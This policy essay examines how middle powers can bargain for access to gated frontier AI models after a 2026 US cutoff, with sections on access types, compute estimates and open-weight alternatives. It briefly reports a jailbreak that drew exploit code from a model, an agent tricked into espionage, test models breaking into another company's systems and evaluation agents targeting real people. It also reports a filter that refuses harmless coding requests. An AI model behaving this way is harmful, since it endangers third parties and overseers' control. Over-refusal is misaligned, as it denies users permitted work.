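# What middle powers can demand when access to frontier AI is restricted

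## Who controls access to frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. As of 2026, almost all of them come from a few firms in the United States and China, such as Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Everyone else uses these models on the firms' terms. Since June 2026, the United States government has shown that it can decide within hours which foreigners may use an American model. A state that relies on such a model and has none of its own therefore has two parties to bargain with, the firm and the firm's government.

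"Frontier" has no settled legal meaning. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Californian threshold. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations more easily than they can measure a model's ability, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers get more ability out of the same amount of computation.

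### Weights and API access

How much access a supplier can take away depends on how the model reaches the user. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model without its developer, who cannot recall the copy. With API access, the user sends requests over the internet to a model running on machines the developer controls. The developer keeps the weights and can log, refuse, or charge for requests, or stop serving the customer altogether.

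The leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models, while several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Open weights protect users from a cutoff (the withdrawal of access by a firm or its government), at least for the version already downloaded, but the models are less capable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body. They gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The best closed models managed to run code of the attacker's choice using about twenty of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps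 between entry and full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results for those models are closer to what a vetted security partner would get than to what an ordinary subscriber would.

### Middle powers and non-aligned states

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some go by military and economic weight, others by how a state behaves in international institutions or how its diplomats describe it. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, often for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues consider this too narrow because, in their sample, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer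 but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some leverage over how firms deploy their models. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models, though outside estimates put neither company above the Californian threshold. The definition relevant to access is similar, covering states with real economic or diplomatic weight that host no leading frontier developer.

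Non-aligned states, mostly in the global South, joined neither bloc in the Cold War and often bargained as a group. Some are also middle powers. India, for example, helped found the Non-Aligned Movement and is a middle power on most definitions. But middle powers such as Germany and Japan can ask Washington for access as allies, which most non-aligned states cannot do.

Both kinds of state face the same concentration of hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

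### Why suppliers hold models back

Gated access means releasing a model only to users whom its developer or a government has approved. *Cut Off*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, gives the fullest account of the four motives that recur in the debate: preventing misuse, preventing copying, rationing scarce computing power, and serving the strategic interests of the supplier's government.

Misuse is the reason developers themselves give for restricting access. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and giving it to defenders some weeks early lets them patch before attackers can use it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it linked to China, had tricked its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and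 Rogoyski, who recount the case, also point out that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so restricting access is one defence among several and perhaps not the most important. An access agreement can do a good deal to prevent misuse, because the supplier is worried about particular users. A buyer can name the organisations that will use the model, let the supplier monitor them and accept penalties for leaks.

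A rival can copy a model by stealing its weights or by distillation. Stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model, so developers are wary of running their models in foreign data centres with poor security. In distillation, a rival buys ordinary API access, collects the strong model's answers and trains a cheaper model on them. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek, owe part of their success to distillation. If that is right, a developer has about half a year to earn back the cost of each model. A buyer can offer secure facilities to guard against theft, and identity checks and usage monitoring to guard against distillation. Leicht notes that many employees of the leading labs regard distillation as a technical problem with a straightforward fix. If they are right, distillation is a weak reason to deny access to whole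 countries.

Computing power is scarce, and every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could be serving someone else, whereas a second copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing. Leicht describes Anthropic as so short of capacity that it looked for space in other companies' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. Cheaper computation doesn't solve the problem for buyers who need the newest model, because this year's best model will be cheap next year, but the best model by then will cost more than this year's did. Buyers can bargain by offering electricity and data centres, which directly relieve the shortage.

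Agreements help least when the supplier government restricts access in its own interest. Leicht gives the example of an intelligence agency that holds a stock of secret software flaws. It would want to know which of them a new model can find, and to use them before anyone else gets the patch. He also expects an American administration to use access as a bargaining chip in disputes over tariffs or food standards. A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't help here, because the government would be the one refusing access. A treaty or an investment can give that government more to lose by refusing, but Leicht concedes that access stays contingent as long as the two governments' interests diverge.

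### April to June 2026

The current arrangements began with a company's decision. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Leicht recalls officials in allied capitals scrolling through the list of partners and finding a limited selection of American corporations. OpenAI then restricted its comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through its own scheme, Daybreak. Access was valuable to Glasswing's partners, who by late May had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in a month, according to InfoQ (2026).

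On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. The same day, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI that lets developers volunteer their most capable models for a government preview before any other partner sees them. The order leaves the threshold for "covered" models classified, so foreign governments cannot plan around it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which lets regulators demand access to a model under published articles of law.

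On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against cyberattack and other misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model without a Commerce licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

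A report by researchers at Amazon triggered the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. They had found a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic protested the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt every developer's releases. Two weeks later it published tests in which eight other models, some much weaker, all reproduced the exploit demonstration.

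Anthropic has a stake in this dispute, and the government had a case for the block. The administration faced a bypass of unknown reach in a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell generally without restrictions. Anthropic also admits that there was no agreed scale for judging how serious such a bypass was. It has since proposed one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the dispute might have been about the bypass's score. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote at the time that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, which InfoQ read as a sign that the block might be temporary.

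### How one letter could do this

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one named company that specified exports now need a licence. Normally, exporters check whether their products fall under published controls. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

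Mayer Brown's lawyers think the risk finding has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but they call the reach of the June letter novel. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights. The June letter covered the model itself and treated remote use over an API as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which companies had relied on, Commerce had said that using software on someone else's server was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. The letter also turned a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries into a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their purpose.

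An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. If a court accepted that argument, the department would need new legislation to issue another such directive. That offers dependent states little reassurance, because the letter went to the supplier and no foreign government was a party to it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

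### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still unavailable. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), some delegates raised the matter with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' diplomatic sources said these might be countries or companies.

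European leaders made most of the public requests for access. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed to mutual interest at a working lunch attended by Donald Trump and the heads of the AI firms. She said that Europe and America already use each other's technology and that their financial systems are connected. The financial connection mattered because no European bank yet had access to Mythos. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that the technology should be available to all countries and that Europe had to catch up. In private, diplomats used an argument more likely to persuade Washington, saying that trusted partners should share innovations if they wanted to keep China from catching up.

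The leaders agreed on much less in writing. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) lists commitments to share data, evaluate AI models impartially by common methods, and exchange more information through the G7's group of cyber experts. None of these commitments gives anyone access to a model. French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks, and reports followed of an American-led coalition built on trusted partners. RUSI judged that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

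The phrase resurfaced with a different meaning ten days later, on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg and quoted in Fortune (2026). These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, more than 100 of them according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so a Canadian working for an approved American utility could use the model while the Canadian government could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

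### The release regime since July

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government early access for official testers to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and a share of its computing power for government research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick describing work with the firm "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits poorly with the executive order of 2 June, which had presented the process as voluntary.

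Approved American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for its wider circle of domestic and international Glasswing partners. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes a European Commission spokesman who looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos and said that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. That same month, several European governments had joined Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a say in the rules, telling Axios that strategic partners should have a part in the process so that both sides apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Axios also reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access whenever it saw fit.

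On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the CNBC report, the firms' partner lists needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary. Both accounts can be true, because a firm whose main product has just been shut down by letter has reason to volunteer.

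By the autumn, the usual practice was to release a safeguarded version to everyone and a less restricted one to approved users. At the start of September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra that week. Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, which means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Organisations in the Daybreak scheme got access first and paying customers some days later, while only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) links the change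 in OpenAI's release strategy to an incident in July, when models it was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The government's role remained unclear. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Fortune (2026) that the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government, but declined to explain the process for fear of misstating it. If a senior figure at a supplier will not describe the process, a foreign ministry has little chance of working out what it requires.

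Anthropic divides access to its current models in the same way. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announces that Fable 5.2 is available to all users and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply through one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and for the life sciences. Ordinary customers lose very little outside these restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards step in. A foreign manufacturer or tax office can get nearly everything frontier models offer by opening an account. A foreign agency that defends power grids needs the restricted capabilities, and to use Mythos 5.2 it must pass Anthropic's vetting and, by default, let the firm keep its data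 for thirty days.

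## Choosing what kind of access to ask for

A government that asks a supplier for "access" could end up with anything from a subscription to a copy of the model. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues sort what leading AI states and firms might share into three groups: the resources for building AI (computing power, data, skilled people, training methods), the use of finished systems, and money. They find three motives behind calls for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the states doing the sharing. A government should decide on its own motive before choosing what to ask for, because it can get the access it requested and still miss its aim. For example, cheap API access may raise productivity, but it does little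 for a government that mainly fears dependence on the United States.

At least eight kinds of access are worth telling apart. They run, very roughly, from the cheapest for the supplier to the most expensive.

### Ordinary use and early use

An ordinary API account requires only computation from the supplier, which the customer pays for. It is enough for most government work outside cybersecurity and biology, but the buyer sends its data through foreign machines and can lose the service overnight, as happened in June 2026.

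For poorer countries the first obstacle is price. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Firms could charge less in those countries, or supplier governments could subsidise use or lend buyers the money. The US Export-Import Bank has lent for American AI, but it authorised less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023. The market may widen access without this help, however. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in the summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that API prices are falling rapidly and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. A government with limited bargaining power probably shouldn't devote much of it to ordinary use.

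Early access for defenders of critical systems, which Anthropic offers through Project Glasswing, gives a power company or a bank time to patch flaws in its own systems. The supplier pays for vetting and support and takes the risk of a leak. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the organisations added to the project in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start.

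Early access was revoked less uniformly than one would expect. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, relays a Bloomberg report that some of the roughly 200 organisations with the April preview kept it after the June order, while newer versions became unavailable. The two that confirmed this, Dragos and Cisco, are both American, so it gives foreign buyers little reassurance.

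### How the EU got Mythos for its cybersecurity agency

The European Union took five months to get early use for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. In April, Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic and had learned something about how Mythos worked, but it did not have the model to test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, director of the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models, told a European Parliament committee that discussions with Anthropic had not produced access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had declined the committee's invitation, citing short notice. That month, thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, calling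 for ENISA to get the model.

OpenAI took the opportunity to offer a cyber model to the Commission and the member states, in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its "OpenAI for Countries" programme. A Commission spokesman contrasted one company "proactively offering" access with another with which the Commission had "good exchanges" but nothing to announce, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*.

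Negotiations began in earnest at the end of May. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available to the bloc, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The two sides then had to agree on terms. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks who wanted a framework "guaranteeing secure access" on the European side, and an ENISA source who stressed that nothing was confirmed yet.

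Constantin counts ENISA among those cut off by the order of 12 June, but the terms of its access were not yet settled, so ENISA probably lost a promise of access rather than a working account. Lifting the order didn't restore that promise, because Mythos 5 came back for American organisations first.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), set out on 7 July, criticises suppliers for often not disclosing the criteria by which they choose partners. With ENISA's help, the Commission plans to write a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026, with criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers applying for access. It wants suppliers to tell Europe early about planned access schemes, and it wants a plan for what the EU does if a supplier or a foreign government withdraws a model.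 It will also explore joint procurement where Europe needs timely access for general use. These are sensible requests, but the Blueprint will put no new obligations on suppliers, and The Record points out that the whole plan has no legal force.

The AI Act does carry legal force, and since 2 August the Commission has been able to request a general-purpose model for evaluation, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover. These powers let a regulator examine a model for risk, but they would not entitle ENISA or a Polish grid operator to use the model to defend a network. The law firm CMS also considers it unclear, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, whether the Act covers a model that its developer blocks in the EU. If a regulator presses too hard on a gated model, the developer may stop offering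 it in Europe altogether.

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency got access after a three-month delay and may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Negotiations over how much it could use the model had lasted through the summer, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, reports The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It got GPT-6 Astra much faster than Mythos 5, within about a week of OpenAI releasing it on 3 September, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. TNW also notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure produced the agreement or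 Anthropic would have agreed anyway, so other governments cannot tell from this case whether a similar campaign would work for them.

ENISA's access was still limited. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier, and Anthropic has since released 5.2. Neither side disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing, and a model with its cyber safeguards on is far less useful for finding flaws. Neither announced a commitment about later versions or a remedy if access stops. The agreement also covers only one agency, so European hospitals and power companies must apply to Anthropic themselves.

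By the time the EU had agreed terms for one version, the supplier was selling the next one. A request for "Mythos 5" becomes outdated in a few months. Asking for whatever model the supplier currently gives its approved domestic partners, within a fixed number of days of their getting it, would remain useful, but would be harder for a supplier to grant.

### Testing before release

A national institute that tests a model before release learns what capabilities are coming, and its staff learn how to measure them, but it does not get a tool for daily use. Testing costs the supplier little money, but the model may have its filters switched off, so a careless tester can do damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) declared a security incident on 28 July 2026 after agents in one of its cyber evaluations had targeted real people and organisations.

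Britain has had the best access of this kind outside the United States. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, while its German counterpart had only conversations, and found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. The companies benefit too. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI and its American equivalent, CAISI, as a way to strengthen their own safeguards. AISI has been building cyber tests since 2023, and few governments can offer a supplier skilled people who will attack its defences and report what they find.

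But the collaboration is voluntary, and in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's account that this was the first time a major model was released without the institute seeing it, and that British officials feared American labs were turning protectionist. Comparable American bodies did get the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave no explanation. AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later in the autumn. Still, Britain had no more right to the next model than ENISA did, even though it had a longer relationship with the labs than any other middle power and something valuable to trade.

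### Reserving computing capacity

Permission to use a model is of little use if the supplier has no spare chips to run it on. Under a capacity reservation, the supplier promises to keep a stated number of tokens per second free for one customer. (A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) Amazon and Microsoft already sell such reservations to companies, and Anthropic promised the US government a share of its computing power for research as part of the June settlement. The supplier gives up what other customers would have paid for that capacity. The buyer mainly risks paying for capacity that sits idle at night. Because the supplier keeps the machines, it can revoke a reservation as fast as an API account.

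How much should a government reserve? Suppose five million workers each use one million output tokens a day. That is

5,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 5 trillion tokens a day,

and dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 58 million tokens a second. If each accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) produces 1,000 tokens a second, the country needs some 58,000 of them.

The 1,000 is an assumption, but DeepSeek has published numbers that can replace it. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, the Chinese developer used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, to produce 168 billion output tokens. That works out at

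168 billion ÷ (86,400 × 226.75 × 8) ≈ 1,070 tokens per second per chip,

which brings the country's requirement to about 54,000 chips. DeepSeek also gave a more flattering figure of 14,800 output tokens a second per server, or 1,850 per chip, which would cut the requirement to about 31,000. That one counts only the servers writing the answers and leaves out those that read the users' prompts, so a buyer who plans with it will come up short.

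The rough assumption was therefore about right for an early-2025 model on those chips. A bigger model would produce fewer tokens per chip, and newer chips would produce more. The demand side is much less certain. If all five million people work the same eight hours, the peak is three times the average and the requirement rises to about 162,000 chips. A million output tokens a day is also around 750,000 words per worker, which makes sense only if each worker has software agents running almost constantly. If each worker instead used 10,000 tokens a day, as a fairly heavy chatbot user might, the same workforce would need about 540 chips with use spread evenly over the day. This hundredfold difference in assumed use outweighs everything else in the calculation, so I would treat any national "compute need" as an estimate of how far agents will spread.

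A negotiator should also ask for tokens per second at peak hours, on the supplier's current model, and let the supplier decide how many chips to use. A promise of 54,000 chips loses value if the next model needs twice as many to do the same work.

### Hosting the model or holding its weights

The supplier can run the same model in a data centre on the buyer's territory. The buyer's data then stay under the buyer's law, and the machines add to the local power and data-centre industry. But the supplier has to protect its weights in a building it may not own, in a country whose security it has to trust.

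SAP and OpenAI announced a service of this type for the German public sector in September 2025, to run in data centres in Germany through SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud. SAP planned for 4,000 AI chips, which at DeepSeek's rate would serve about 370,000 workers using a million tokens a day each, or 37 million chatbot users using 10,000 each. The United Arab Emirates went further and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how Abu Dhabi traded capital, energy and its geopolitical position for a place in the American data-centre system and access to advanced models.

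Hosting models domestically protects a country's data better than its access. An American firm would have had to obey the June order in Frankfurt as well as in Virginia. The host government could seize the data centre, but the supplier can encrypt the weights so that the machines can't run the model without its keys. Chatham House calls Emirati-style alignment with a superpower a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access over the long term.

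Holding the weights gives the buyer more protection, and there are weaker and stronger versions. In the weakest, the buyer has the machines but cannot read the weights. Google has sold Gemini this way since 2025, on servers in the customer's own data centre that can run without an internet connection. Early customers included Singaporean government agencies. In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party keeps a copy of the weights and hands it over if a defined event occurs, such as a cutoff. Companies have long bought this protection for ordinary software, in case the vendor goes bankrupt. In the strongest version, the buyer has a copy of the weights it can read and use, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

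Suppliers have good reasons to resist handing over the weights. Anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards by further training, and a single leak makes the model available to everyone, so even a friendly government has to protect the weights as well as the developer does. The buyer gets a model that starts to become outdated as soon as it is delivered, and still needs chips to run it. Dennis and colleagues make the same point about open models, which are free to download but can be expensive to run and build on.

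### Training, technology and money

Technology transfer can mean anything from a training course, which costs the supplier very little, to the detailed recipe for a frontier model, which accounts for nearly all of the firm's value. Dennis and colleagues give the example of Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, which are opening an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion programme for Kenya. The lab is meant to help local organisations build AI services, which is far less than teaching them to train a frontier model.

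Skills are the hardest thing for a supplier to take back, but skilled people can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that in 2022 only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. They also warn that the inputs depend on one another, so chips are of little use to a country without engineers, and a published training method is of little use without chips and data. A buyer that wants to build its own models has to ask for several inputs together, since a supplier can look generous by providing just one at little risk to itself. The security objection is also stronger for these inputs than for API use, because a state that can train its own models can train a dangerous one without anyone's permission.

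Money is the most flexible thing to receive. Clare and colleagues list voluntary pledges by firms to give away profits above some threshold, and a global fund or bond that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. Shares are harder to take away than pledges, which firms can easily drop, and some states have bought them directly: Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX put money into OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. A small shareholding brings a return if the firm does well, but no right to use its models. A finance ministry worried about losing tax revenue to foreign AI firms might reasonably put money first, though a cybersecurity agency would have no use for it.

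### What states have demanded together

Collective demands have focused on resources and skills much more than on gated models. The G77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" in its Havana declaration of September 2023 and objected to dominant states using their position to hold back others' development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which China sponsored and many G77 members backed. India made "democratising AI resources" a theme of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the closing declaration took note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely.

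The timing explains some of this. The New Delhi summit took place two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, when most governments could still buy the best models on sale and mainly lacked the money, chips and engineers to use them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July, a few weeks after the June controls. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the Dialogue as a possible venue for talks on benefit sharing, but the General Assembly set it up as a forum for discussion, with no power to bind governments or companies.

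*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" through which member states would get legitimate access to advanced AI. States could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI, so suppliers would get something in return. The paper presents this as one of the more speculative uses of such a body. The Collaborative would need a supplier state willing to let a joint institution decide who gets its best models.

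## Pricing the alternative of building a model

Until a supplier state accepts a body like that, each buyer negotiates alone, and its bargaining power depends on what it would use or do if it got no deal or lost the access it had. A government that can run a nearly equal model at home can reject bad terms, but one with no alternative will probably accept them.

The fallback also limits what access is worth. If a free model is only a few months behind, a government that contracts for the newest closed model gains only those months. They matter far more to a grid operator under attack than to a tax office, so a negotiator needs to estimate the fallback's cost in money and its delay in months for each use. Governments mostly discuss three fallbacks: running an open-weight model domestically, training a national model somewhat below the frontier, and training a frontier model jointly with other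 states.

### Running an open-weight model at home

For general work, open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had set earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Other measures give a longer lag than Kimi's 93 days. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese firm Zhipu in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish. It found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price.

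Cybersecurity is the weak spot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared the original Kimi K3 with closed models. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 browser flaws. It completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. It still beat GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, by six steps out of 32. The size of the gap is uncertain because Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark and nobody was defending the simulated network.

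AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI tested through most of 2025. A long attack run cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 soon lost its lead among open models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, an ability Anthropic first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but they also cite CAISI's finding of 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it where closed models stood six to seven months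 before. ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September. The EU had negotiated access to a stronger model than GLM-5.3, but by then any government could download one with roughly the abilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

The cost comes from the hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and AMD (2026) describes running the model on eight of its largest accelerators, which is enough for a trial. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use, according to Northflank, a hosting company. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at three to five billion dollars, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that price, 64 chips cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million.

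A country needs many more. On DeepSeek's early-2025 figures, five million workers using 10,000 tokens a day each need about 540 chips, which would cost

540 × $30,000 to $50,000 ≈ $16 million to $27 million.

If each of them had software agents using a million tokens a day, the 54,000 chips required would cost $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as the DeepSeek model behind these figures, so the real cost would probably be higher, and electricity and staff would add to it. Woodward and Rogoyski's own estimate for government and critical infrastructure is tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would buy a few thousand chips at most, plenty for chatbots but not enough for a whole workforce of agents.

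### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

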